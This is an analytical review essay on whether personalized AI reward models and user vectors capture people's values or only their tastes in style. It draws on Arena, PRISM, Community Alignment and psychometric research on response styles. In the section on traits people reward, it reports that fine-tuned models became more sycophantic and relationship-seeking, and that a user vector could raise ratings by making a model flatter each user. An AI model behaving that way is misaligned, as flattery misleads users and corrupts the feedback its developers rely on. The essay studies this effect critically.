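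Length is different because its average weight is larger than its spread, and only 9 percent of users prefer shorter responses. The preference for longer responses, the best-known stylistic preference in human feedback, is therefore largely a shared bias, although its strength varies from person to person.

Links have the largest spread, but only 4 percent of responses contain one, so even a strong preference about links seldom affects a vote. The last column of the table therefore shows each spread multiplied by the feature's standard deviation across responses. By that measure, links, emoji and length contribute about equally to differences between users.

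The spreads for positive and negative tone are close to zero, which is evidence against tone being one of the main ways individual tastes differ. But both estimates are imprecise. The standard error for positive tone is 0.18, and when Fradkin and colleagues simulated votes with a true spread of 0.05, their method returned 0.19 on average.

An earlier study of the same Arena releases found more disagreement about tone. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, also fitted a random-coefficients model and estimated spreads of 0.43 for positive tone and 0.42 for negative tone. Caoui's model has no accuracy score for individual responses and treats votes with the same user identifier as one person's, either of which might explain the difference. Even so, tone comes below bold text at 0.68, tables at 0.85, length at 1.1 and emoji at 1.2. (The two studies' figures for length are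 not comparable, because Fradkin and colleagues use the logarithm of length.)

Caoui also found that how much voters valued a chatbot's measured ability depended more on the prompt than on the person, while how much they valued its formatting, readability and tone depended more on the person. This is good support for the stylistic view, since people seem to agree broadly about the worth of a capable chatbot and to disagree about how it should present its answers.

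### The weight on accuracy

Accuracy, which is not a matter of style, has the largest effect on votes in Fradkin and colleagues' model. If two responses have the same style and come from the same chatbot, a voter with average tastes prefers one scored 7 for accuracy to one scored 3 in 73 percent of cases. Making a response one standard deviation longer gives it a 60 percent chance of winning.

Users also differ widely in how much accuracy matters to them. By the model's estimate, 16 percent put no weight on it, while a user at the 75th percentile weighs it 1.6 times as heavily as the average user. Multiplying the spread in these weights by the variation between responses, as in the table, gives roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for accuracy, about twice the figure for any single style feature.

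The 16 percent figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, the model fits the votes equally well and estimates that 10 percent of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A version with three types of user fits better than either. In it, 35 percent of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48 percent give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17 percent give it 5.3 times the average. The share of indifferent users is therefore uncertain, but in all three versions users differ greatly in how much weight they give accuracy.

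This result fits neither "values" nor "taste in style". Correcting an error changes what a response claims, so a preference for accuracy is not a stylistic taste. It might reflect a value such as honesty, but a voter who cares about the truth and misses an error votes the same way as one who doesn't care. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed errors of this kind, especially in assertive answers. Some of the variation may also come from mistakes by the AI judge. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, score a sample, and the two judges agreed on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for an estimated 81 percent of responses.

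### Learning a taste and acting on it

Fradkin and colleagues used simulated users to estimate how much a chatbot service would gain from knowing each user's tastes. They drew these users from the estimated bell curves and did not fit a vector to any real voter. For each prompt, the simulated service chose which of ten chatbots' answers to show. Choosing for the average user beat always showing the answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 54 percent of the time, and choosing with full knowledge of the user's tastes beat it 65 percent of the time.

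A real service would have to learn those tastes. In another simulation, 200 artificial users each made 40 choices between two answers. The service started with the average taste and revised its estimate after every choice. After ten choices, it had closed 29 percent of the gap in user satisfaction between serving the average taste and serving each user's exact tastes. After 40, it had closed 58 percent, and the answers it picked beat Gemini's 60 percent of the time.

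A service can evidently personalize answers well while many entries in a user's vector are still poor estimates. When the researchers instead paired chatbots at random, as Arena does, the correlation between estimated and true tastes averaged only 0.39 after 40 choices. Describing a person from their vector therefore takes more data than choosing better answers for them.

The simulations also suggest that the thirteen style features miss part of what distinguishes users. If each user had to use only one chatbot, the best choice for 53 percent of them would differ from the best choice for the average user. That share falls to 27 percent if users differ only in their tastes in style, and to 47 percent if they differ only in their tastes for the chatbots' attributes, such as whether a chatbot reasons at length before it answers. Because Arena's chatbots are anonymous, an apparent taste for reasoning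 models must reflect something in the answers that the style features and accuracy score do not measure. It could be thoroughness, or the advice and opinions that those models tend to give.

Fradkin and colleagues also tested steering, which means telling a single chatbot what the user likes. For each of 100 artificial users, they turned the strongest style tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as to keep answers short or leave out emoji. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 prompts with and without the instructions. The instructions were specific to the user they were written for. The steered answer won 68 percent of the time under that user's tastes, but only 49 percent under the average user's tastes. Under a different user's tastes, it was slightly worse on average than the unsteered answer.

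Links accounted for 42 percent of the gain from steering, and emoji, tables and length for most of the rest. In a related comparison against Gemini's original answers, steered answers also won 68 percent of the time, and 61 percent when the researchers set the value of links to zero. The fitted model scored all these comparisons, and a link raises the score even if it does not work. The experiment shows that Gemini can follow instructions about style and that doing so raises its score. No person judged the steered answers, so the experiment does not confirm that real users would be as pleased.

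### Values and changes of mind

The estimates cannot show that style matters more than values, because the model does not measure values. It has no variable for whether a response leans traditional or secular, or favors autonomy or security. If such differences decided thousands of votes, their influence would appear as random error or as a taste for certain chatbots. If traditional answers also tended to be longer, some of that influence would appear as a taste for length.

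Arena's prompts may give voters few chances to express their values. Fradkin and colleagues classify 38 percent of the prompts as requests for information, 19 percent as writing and 16 percent as practical guidance. Another 20 percent or so are coding and mathematics. Two correct answers to a coding question can differ greatly in formatting but rarely differ in moral outlook. A finding that style divides Arena's voters may therefore not apply to people who discuss religion or family life with a chatbot.

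The estimated spreads may also include changes in one person's preferences. Someone who wants a table when comparing phones but not in a letter of condolence looks, in this model, like two people with opposite tastes. Fradkin and colleagues adjust for the prompt with three summary scores, which cannot capture every such change, and they treat each vote as independent. They acknowledge that they cannot separate lasting differences between people from changes between votes. Their simulations may overstate what a user vector could learn because they assume that all of the spread is lasting.

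Linking votes by user, as Caoui does, helps only a little. The two Arena releases contain 241,768 votes from 164,754 users or sessions, fewer than 1.5 votes each on average, and the 2025 release does not link a person's sessions. PRISM participants held several conversations, which provide some evidence of lasting taste. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) finds that participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. In Community Alignment, however, length does not predict choices, so a taste that is prominent on Arena may hardly matter when people compare different responses.

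## The case that user vectors hold little about the individual

If people differ in their values or tastes, a vector learned from one person's choices should predict that person's later choices better than a model shared by everyone. Eldagla and colleagues found no such improvement in two large collections of real choices, Community Alignment and PRISM. Their results suggest that user vectors fitted to these data capture what users have in common and almost nothing that distinguishes one user from another.

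### Setting the personal part to zero

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, rests on the split of each user's weights into a shared part w̄ and a personal deviation δ_u. For each pair, let Δ be a frozen reward model's embedding of the preferred response minus its embedding of the rejected one. The method chooses the base reward functions V, the shared weights and all the deviations together, so as to minimize

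−mean[log σ(Δ · V(w̄ + δ_u))] + λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ mean[‖V δ_u‖²]

The first term shrinks as the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The other two penalize large rewards, and the constants λ_pop and λ_δ set their strength. The last penalty keeps each person's deviation near zero unless that person's choices clearly differ from everyone else's.

After fitting, the researchers set every δ_u to zero and measured the change in accuracy on conversation turns excluded from the training data.

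The Community Alignment test used 200 English-language participants with at least 50 pairs each and a median of 225, far more than most personalized systems could expect from a user. The full model predicted about 67 percent of the held-out choices, up from 64 percent for the initial reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point and smaller than the variation between runs. The whole three-point improvement therefore came from the shared part.

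Eldagla and colleagues tried nine values of λ_δ, the strength of the penalty, which could have produced this result by flattening real differences between people if set too high. The personal part made no reliable difference at any value, even with the penalty switched off. It also didn't help for the 141 participants with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the result on Community Alignment.

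They also tested new users by fitting the model to 140 participants, freezing V and w̄, and learning only a deviation for each of the other 60. The table compares predictions from the population direction alone with predictions that include each new user's deviation.

| Pairs from each new user | Population direction alone | With personal deviation | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
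| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

Adapting to the person never beat treating them as an average user. With five pairs, adapting did worse by 0.0124 (as a proportion), but that difference is no larger than its spread over three runs. These figures are therefore better evidence that adaptation didn't help than that it did harm.

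The same data give little support for the claim that vectors capture a taste for length. A rule that picks the answer with more words is right for 50.8 percent of 66,540 held-out pairs, and a rule based on the number of characters does no better than guessing. Users could have opposite tastes that cancel out in these averages. In that case the personal deviations should have helped, provided that the embeddings register length, but they did not.

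The population direction is related to some concepts that people can name. The researchers compared it with directions for eleven concepts. It aligned with seven of them more strongly than chance, and most strongly with confidence, helpfulness and fluency. A concept labeled "values" was not among the seven. All the alignments are weak, and they change depending on which language model writes the examples that define each concept.

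"Population" also means the people and prompts in one dataset. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8 percent of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6 percent for the original reward model without any fitting.

### Checking that the method can find personal preferences

These results would mean little if the method could not detect personal preferences at all, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data with preferences they had planted. A language model wrote 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, varying the responses along ten concepts. Each of 60 artificial users liked some concepts and disliked others, and all of them judged the same pool of responses.

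In one run, a single direction for everybody predicted 52 percent of these users' choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91 percent. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 percentage points. On PRISM and Community Alignment, that difference was about zero.

The second check used PRISM's real responses. The researchers picked a direction in the embedding space, removed any existing preference along it, and injected an artificial one. Half of the users favored responses further along the direction, and the other half favored the opposite. With about 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54 percent without the injected preference to 83 percent with it. A user's own direction predicted 88 percent of choices with the injected preference, compared with 57 percent for a single shared direction.

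The two checks rule out a broken method. The second also shows that PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a strong preference, but a realistic preference might be much weaker. The smallest injected signal was half as long as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If those differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference along any one direction would be 1/64 of the total length, and the injected signal would be 32 times that. Real embeddings are less even, but the injected signal was surely easier to find than most people's attachment to tradition.

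The artificial users were also unusually consistent. The researchers discarded pairs where a user had almost no preference, and the remaining choices always followed the planted weights. Even so, when the method had to tell the users apart, it matched only about half of them to their own directions.

The experiment with artificial users shows that the method can recover planted tastes, many of them stylistic, but not that it could recover a value. When Eldagla and colleagues built these users, they found that the directions for "values" and "safety" were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98. They kept only diversity from the cluster of overlapping quality concepts and added six concepts about style.

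Eldagla and colleagues accept that the real data may still contain weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings encode differently. A weighted sum would also struggle with a preference that reverses between topics. Their null result is most convincing for Community Alignment, where people made many choices. On PRISM, other methods have found small gains, such as the 1.7 points Lee and colleagues reported, and a method that learns a different kind of vector might pick up something this one misses.

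### A formatting fault in LoRe

LoRe had seemed to show that user vectors help a great deal on PRISM. Bose and colleagues reported that, with fewer than four examples per person, it correctly predicted 71.0 percent of choices, compared with 62.5 percent for a single shared model. It did just as well on people outside its training data as on those in it.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's published code, they got an accuracy of about 98 percent, which is implausibly high for predicting human choices. They traced it to the data preparation code, which stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a Python list, which kept its punctuation in the reward model's input. A chosen answer might read *Talk to a friend first.* and a rejected one *['Talk to a friend first.']*. The model could separate chosen from rejected responses by the brackets and quotation marks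 alone, whatever the answers said and whoever was choosing.

Held-out data could not reveal the fault because it contained the same punctuation. The fault also made all the base reward functions converge on the one direction that separates text with brackets from text without them. LoRe's weights must add up to one, so if its base functions are identical, every user has the same reward function, whatever their weights. Such a model can score 98 percent while containing no information about individuals.

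Eldagla and colleagues corrected the problem by formatting both responses as plain text. Out of 12,999 turns, they also removed 151 that had no rejected response, which the code had represented as an empty pair of brackets. Accuracy then fell from about 0.98 to 0.59, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from.

They found a second fault in LoRe's option to pull its base functions toward the direction that the original reward model uses to score responses. The code loaded that model without its scoring layer and took a column of numbers from an internal layer instead, so it pulled the base functions toward an arbitrary direction.

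Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the formatting fault affected the published accuracies. But the published figure was 71 percent and the faulty code gives 98 percent, so it is unclear how the fault affected the original results, or how LoRe and the shared model would have compared on clean data.

LoRe did poorly on Community Alignment too, even with clean data. Its vectors memorized particular pairs, so it reproduced 99.5 percent of the choices it trained on but predicted only 61 percent of new ones, three points below the original reward model.

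Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun LoRe's test on summaries of Reddit posts, for which 40 crowdworkers had each labeled about 4,000 pairs. When LoRe learned its base functions from 150 examples per worker, it predicted 66.5 percent of choices correctly, compared with 63.7 percent for a shared model. This 2.8-point gain is now better evidence for LoRe than its PRISM result, although it also needs checking with corrected code.

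### What returning PRISM participants preferred

How accurately a reward model predicts people's past choices may not reflect what they think of a personalized model's answers. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports that, on three datasets, this accuracy was a poor basis for choosing a reward model. A more direct test is to give people a model trained on their own choices and ask whether they like it.

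For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after they had first rated responses. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters;
- a pooled model, which was the generic model after further training on all PRISM participants' choices together;
- a personalized model, trained on the same choices but with a user vector for each participant;
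- a prompted model, which received a written description of the participant and had no further training.

The personalized model used the soft-token design of Li, Lipton and Liu, with a user vector that took up the space of ten words.

Participants held four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they sent one opening message to all four models and picked the best reply. They then talked with all four, for at least two minutes in total, before ranking and rating them.

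The personalized model received 31.8 percent of first choices, the pooled model 28.5 percent, the generic model 22.0 percent and the prompted model 17.7 percent. The pooled model had no information about who was writing, yet its lead over the generic model was about two-thirds as large as the personalized model's. The next table gives the results relative to the generic model, before and after adjusting for reply length.

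| Compared with the generic model | Personalized | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the first choice | 1.46 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| … adjusted for length | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Odds of ranking best after the conversation | 1.70 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| … adjusted for length | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Rating, in points out of 100 | +5.78 | +4.33 | −3.61 |
| … adjusted for length | +3.26 | +2.54 | −1.96 |

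The difference between the personalized and pooled models is small on every measure. It is borderline significant for first choices (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correcting for multiple comparisons) and not significant for rankings. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a participant would rank the personalized model above the pooled one 51 percent of the time.

The rating gap of 1.46 points is significant, but technical failures may have inflated it. The pooled model failed to produce a reply more often, and participants gave much lower ratings when that happened. The main analysis adjusts for these failures. If the researchers instead exclude the affected conversations, the gap falls to 0.9 points, and if they exclude every participant who encountered a failure, it falls to 0.4.

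The participants' wishes seem to have been stable over the two years, so changes in the participants are a less likely reason for the small gap. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still described their preferences.

### Whether the remaining advantage is personal

Training on PRISM may have merely taught the models to write more. Both fine-tuned models wrote longer opening replies, averaging 355 characters compared with the generic model's 306, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Kirk and colleagues reply that the personalized model kept a significant advantage over the generic one on all three measures after adjusting for length. They take this as a sign that individual vectors encode preferences beyond a liking for long answers.

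The adjustment does show that length doesn't explain all of the personalized model's advantage over the generic model. But that advantage could come from the pooled choices of 1,500 people, which the personalized model also learned from, so the pooled model is the right comparison for a claim about individuals. After the adjustment, the pooled and personalized models are equally likely to rank best. The gap between their ratings halves to 0.72 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero given that its standard error was 0.68 before the adjustment.

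First choices are more favorable to the personal vector. The two models' opening replies were equally long on average, so adjusting for length barely changes the ratio between their odds, which is about 1.1. This is the experiment's best sign that the vectors contributed something.

Even a reliable difference between the two models would not prove that the benefit came from information about the individual. The personalized model was trained differently and had extra parameters, so it might be slightly better for everyone. Giving some participants the personalized model with another person's vector would have tested this, but PRISM-X had no such condition.

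One pattern in the results favors the view that vectors capture values. When the terms of Kirk and colleagues' regression are combined for each topic, the personalized model's ratings are 0.3 points below the pooled model's in free conversation, but 1.8 points above them in conversations about values, 2.7 points above on controversial subjects, and about 1.6 points above on emotional wellbeing. The researchers found no significant variation by topic, and the margins of error are several points wide, so chance could easily explain the pattern. It is worth testing with more participants.

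The pooled model may also have been somewhat personalized. Kirk and colleagues point out that different people ask different things, so a model trained on everyone's choices can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. If a religious participant usually asks about faith, the pooled model can adapt to the question without a vector for that person. The gap between the two models could therefore be small even if people differ greatly, as long as their differences show in what they write.

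### Traits that people reward on average

Kirk and colleagues had a language model rate the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the generic and prompted models on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity. They scored slightly lower on willingness to state opinions.

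Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of the first three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, one extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.88 points higher, one of sycophancy with 2.25 and one of relationship-seeking with 1.11. Multiplying each increase by its effect and adding the results gives about 4 points, while the fine-tuned models were rated about 7 points higher than the other two on average. The calculation is rough, and people who like a model may also draw more specific replies from it. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the benefit of fine-tuning could come from traits that raise ratings across the whole group.

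The personalized model scored highest of the four on all three traits, so its narrow lead over the pooled model could have the same source. A user vector that made the model slightly more flattering to each person would raise that person's ratings without recording any value or taste that distinguished them from other participants.

### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographic details, stated values and wishes for an AI. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the real participant's conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

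The simulated participants' overall scores for the models closely matched the human scores, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. They were much worse at matching individuals. GPT-4o picked the same favorite as the real person in 40.1 percent of rounds when it read that person's conversations and in 32.3 percent when it held its own conversations, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Its rankings also depended on the order of the models in its input. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9 percent of the time and the last model best 7.2 percent of the time.

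People are not perfectly consistent either. The model that a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8 percent of rounds, though they made both judgments within minutes. No user vector could predict such judgments perfectly, but 40 percent is still well below 69 percent.

This comparison weakens one of the better pieces of evidence that vectors capture values. In the test by Shenfeld and colleagues that used PRISM profiles, PReF learned each user's weights from choices made by GPT-4o. PReF's success there shows that a vector can capture GPT-4o's simulation of a participant, but in PRISM-X, GPT-4o's simulations poorly predicted what the actual participants preferred.

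## The case that style and values cannot be cleanly separated

Under the definitions, a preference can be both a value and a taste in style, although the positions so far treat it as one or the other. A taste is stylistic because of what the person likes, such as short answers, and a value can be the reason for liking it. For example, someone may want short answers because she thinks it disrespectful to waste people's time.

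The argument against separating the two has three steps:

1. People judge qualities such as honesty or respect from surface features of a reply.
2. If someone consistently wants one of these qualities, a lasting liking for the feature that signals it can express a value.
3. Removing the influence of style from that person's vector may therefore remove part of the value.

The first step would explain why crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors in assertive answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* studies surface cues in PRISM with a lens model, a psychological model of how people use what they can see to judge what they cannot. The second step is weaker, because a taste that can express a value may also have another cause, such as expertise.

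Two more imaginary users show what is at stake in the third step. C and D both like hedged wording. C wants honesty, and judges it partly by hedging and partly by candor, meaning how openly an answer states what is unknown. An answer can be candid without hedging: "Nobody has tested this drug on children." D just likes the sound of cautious prose. Their rewards are

r_C = 0.5 × hedging + 1 × candor
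r_D = 0.5 × hedging

If two answers differ only by one point of hedging, users C and D each pick the more hedged one 62 percent of the time. If they differ only by one point of candor, C picks the more candid one 73 percent of the time and D 50 percent. Deleting the hedging term leaves C with most of the preference for honesty and D with none. But if hedging and candor always vary together in the data, C appears to have only a strong preference for hedging, and deleting that term removes the whole preference for both users.

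### Five tastes that might express values

Hedging is the most plausible example of a style preference that can't be separated from a value. Someone who values intellectual honesty should like "may" and "probably" in an answer about a drug tested in two small trials, and dislike them in an answer about the boiling point of water. That person should also favor an answer that bluntly admits an earlier mistake. Someone who only has a taste for cautious wording would like it in both answers. A vector with a single weight for hedging can't represent this difference and may even reverse it. If half of a person's questions are settled and half are open, the likes and dislikes can cancel, so the user who cares most about honesty gets a weight near zero.

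A user who respects readers' time objects to padding, which is only loosely related to length. She would accept a long answer about a mortgage if every paragraph was useful, and would reject a short one that forced her to ask again. Her choices about text meant for other people would be especially useful for distinguishing this value from a taste for short text. If she asks for an email to forty colleagues, respect for readers gives her a reason to pick the shorter draft, even though it mostly saves their time. A user who merely finds long text tiresome on a phone has less reason to care.

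Deference depends on who is addressing whom. A user who values deference should want a formal letter to a judge and a relaxed note to a younger brother, and should tend to prefer advice that gives weight to the wishes of parents or superiors. If a user likes the same formal register in both letters and shows no such pattern in advice, the preference looks more like a habit, perhaps from years of legal writing. In French and Italian, the choice between the formal and informal "you" marks the relationship between speaker and reader. Changing the pronoun can change the stance of the reply, so this choice falls outside the definition of a stylistic feature.

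Warmth and care are easier to separate. Suppose a man mentions chest pains while asking for an exercise plan. One reply cheers him on, and the other tells him flatly to see a doctor first. Choosing the flat reply is evidence that he values being cared for, and choosing the cheerful one suggests he likes a warm tone. This test would be much harder to design if he had written about a death in the family, because kind words may be most of the help a reply can give.

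This argument needs a check, because it is easy to think of a value that might explain almost any taste. A liking for emoji could express friendliness, and a liking for bullet points could express a love of order. Researchers could test the first explanation by replacing the emoji with equally friendly words. If the user's preference disappears, the emoji mattered as a sign of friendliness; otherwise, the user likes emoji for their own sake. Someone who objects to emoji only in messages of condolence may have a sense of propriety, which should also affect their choices about what to say at a funeral. If a person's opinion of emoji predicts none of their other choices, there is no reason to call it a value.

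### Error or substance in personality tests

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s over a similar problem, response style in questionnaires. Response style looks like contamination, as taste in text does, but either may be part of what the researcher wants to measure.

Lee Cronbach's 1946 paper "Response Sets and Test Validity" treated response sets mainly as error. According to Samuel Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets*, these are habits or passing dispositions that change a person's answers when the same content appears in a different form. For example, some students guess when in doubt and others leave a blank, so two students with the same knowledge get different scores. Cronbach's remedies included telling everyone to answer every question, replacing true–false items with multiple choice, and correcting the result with a separate score for the habit. By 1949, however,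 Cronbach distinguished trivial lasting habits, such as quirks of language, from lasting habits that reflect something significant about personality.

Leonard Rorer argued in a 1965 article, "The Great Response-Style Myth", that researchers had not shown response styles to have much influence on personality questionnaires. Their influence may depend on the questionnaire. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, a paper in *Psychological Bulletin*, concludes that a bias toward agreeing is a major factor on scales of authoritarianism but not on the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire. The authoritarianism scales used ambiguous statements and scored them all in one direction, so a person who agrees when unsure looks authoritarian. Similarly, if the traditional answer in a preference dataset is always the shorter one, a person who prefers short answers looks traditional.

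The best-known evidence for substance concerns social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. Psychologists measure it with statements describing admirable but rare behavior, or common failings. People who claim the virtues and deny the failings score high, which many psychologists took as a sign of distorted answers. McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, compared the self-reports of 215 adults with ratings by their spouses. If high scores reflected distortion, correcting for them should have brought the self-reports closer to the spouses' ratings. In most cases, the correction reduced agreement.

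Correcting self-reports of neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and distress, for desirability scores lowered their correlation with spouses' ratings from 0.58 to 0.49. The desirability scores correlated at −0.49 with self-reported neuroticism. If those scores had been unrelated to the spouses' ratings, the correction would have raised the correlation to about 0.67. It fell because people with high desirability scores also seemed calmer to their spouses. McCrae and Costa concluded that the desirability scales mostly measure real personality, and questioned the widespread practice of correcting for them. A correction for style could damage a user vector in the same way if people who like hedged answers really do tend to value honesty.

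This inference assumes that spouses are unbiased judges, which Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues (2019) dispute in *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings*. They gave the desirability scale to both partners in 70 couples. Spouses who scored high on it rated their partners as less neurotic (a correlation of −0.27), more agreeable (0.24) and more conscientious (0.33). If both partners give flattering ratings, part of their agreement is shared bias, and correcting for desirability can lower the agreement without removing accurate information.

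Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues argue that a spouse's score cannot reflect the partner's personality, so the correlations must come from bias. This conclusion is too strong, because couples may resemble each other, in which case a calm person with a high score may have a calm partner. The sample was also small. Still, their objection applies to any outside check on a user vector. A language model that judges whether a vector reflects someone's values is a poor check if it shares that person's bias toward confident prose.

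*Value priorities and social desirability* (1997) tests whether social desirability is only a bias in how people report their values, using samples of 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students. If it were, people who score high on social desirability should rate all values as more important, or copy the priorities of those around them. The study found weak evidence of the first effect and none of the second. Instead, high scorers in both samples tended to give more importance to values that favor social harmony (conformity, security, benevolence and tradition) and less to values that can disturb it, such as power, pleasure and self-direction. Subtracting social desirability from their answers would therefore have removed some of their attachment to tradition.

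### Response style as a trait

Later researchers treated response style as a characteristic worth measuring. In *A general response style factor*, He and Van de Vijver (2013) studied 548 Dutch nationals and 1,116 immigrants to the Netherlands. They found that four habits formed a single dimension, with extreme and socially desirable answers at one end and agreement and midpoint answers at the other. The dimension was strongly related to personality, and He and Van de Vijver interpret it as a "communication filter" that affects how people describe themselves.

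Such habits also last for years. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016), which uses a German panel, attributes between 49 and 59 percent of the variation in two response styles, on average, to a component that stayed constant for all eight years. The situation also affects how people respond. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, army officer trainees generally gave more desirable answers when applying for their program than three years later, but their ranking relative to one another stayed fairly stable.

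A durable habit belongs to the person, but it could still be one of Cronbach's trivial habits. A link to values would be more persuasive, and *Assessment of the General Response Style* (He and van de Vijver, 2019) looked for one among 3,217 students in 12 countries. The study asked students how often they take strong positions and, separately, how important having strong opinions is to them. It also counted how often each student used the ends and the midpoints of unrelated rating scales.

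Students who thought strong opinions were important also gave more weight to personal success and power (a correlation of 0.35) and to novelty and independence (0.34). These figures are hard to interpret because the students reported their values on a rating scale too. The number of extreme answers correlated positively with all four groups of values in the survey, including openness to change (0.32) and its opposite, conservation (0.20). A habit of giving high ratings would produce that pattern. *Response styles and personality traits*, by He, Bartram and colleagues, avoided much of this problem by using a personality test that makes people choose between statements. It also linked response styles to dominance and competitiveness, but it compared countries, and the same links may not hold between individuals.

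The 2019 study measured habit separately from endorsement, and the same approach would suit the hard cases. Researchers could count how often a user picks hedged answers, and also ask how much it matters to that user that an assistant admits uncertainty. The two measures probably won't match closely, since the importance the students placed on strong opinions correlated with their use of extreme answers at between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the country.

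### Length and the values a model expresses

Style and values can also become entangled in the responses themselves, before any user chooses a preferred one. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently*, Nair and Wang (2025) examined whether language models express the same values in responses of different lengths. They tested models from five families, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of your hospitality.

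In the short version, the model only named one of two actions. Each action had a list of values attached, and an algorithm designed for ranking players in team games identified which values tended to be attached to the chosen action. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it favored most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared. Scores from the two versions correlated only weakly, though somewhat more strongly in models with alignment training.

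Naming an action and writing an essay are different tasks, so comparing them changes more than length. Comparing long answers that give different numbers of arguments is closer to a test of length alone. Value scores from answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either did with scores from answers with 5. Agreement was generally lower on survey questions about subjects such as crime and automation. One model, OLMo, was inconsistent even across repeated answers with the same number of arguments, so length cannot explain all of the disagreement.

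Nair and Wang's results suggest that a user who compares a short answer with a long one may also be comparing different values, even if nobody intended it. An assistant that shortens its answers to suit someone's taste might also change which considerations it puts first. Nair and Wang studied models, so their results do not show that people who like short answers hold different values from people who like long ones.

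### Correlated but distinguishable

Defenders of the distinction can accept all of this. In McCrae and Costa's data, a correlation of −0.49 means that desirability scores account for about 24 percent of the variation in self-reported neuroticism, so the two overlap but are still clearly distinct. *Response Style and Content Measures From Personality Inventories* (Messick, 1960) had already used factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlations, to separate dimensions of content and style that might be correlated.

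Two correlated preferences are distinguishable if they lead to different choices in some cases and predict different things. C's and D's preferences lead to different choices when two answers are equally hedged but one is more candid. C's weight on candor should also predict whether C prefers an assistant that admits it doesn't know, while D's liking for hedges might predict which newspaper columnists D enjoys.

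The conditions are hardest to meet for kind words after a death or the choice between "tu" and "vous" in French, because changing the wording changes how the reply treats its reader. In such cases, style and values cannot be cleanly separated. For hedging, padding and emoji, the obstacle is usually a shortage of suitable pairs, which researchers can write. Until they do, a taste might express a value, which is a reason to be careful about deleting the taste from a user vector but not evidence that the vector contains the value.

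## Whether stated priorities predict what people reward

Researchers can also look for values by asking people what matters to them and checking whether their ratings match what they say. If a participant says that factual answers matter most to her, her ratings should favor factual answers more strongly than other people's do. In the PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues noted that participants' reasons for particular choices correlated only weakly with their survey answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu examine that gap in detail in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*.

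Before their conversations, PRISM participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to say how important it was that a language model be factual, helpful, well written, safe and creative, that it summarize multiple viewpoints, and that it reflect their own values or cultural perspectives. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared 1,396 participants' answers with their ratings of 29,347 responses. They used only the responses to each opening message, so each comparison holds the person and the question constant.

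Nearly everyone wanted factual and helpful answers, and these qualities averaged 89 and 90 on the importance slider. Ratings for reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54 and varied much more. To find out what each person put first, the researchers standardized the seven ratings within each person.

Most of these priorities are not values as defined here. A wish for factual answers may come from a value such as honesty, but none of the sliders covered tradition, autonomy or security. The item that mentions values records how far people think a model should reflect them, but not which values people hold.

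### Judging qualities from cues

In the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed, readers infer how factual an answer is from cues such as its length, numbers and tone. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write it as two equations that use the same visible cues, X₁ to X_k:

judgment = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + a_kX_k + error
true quality = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b_kX_k + error

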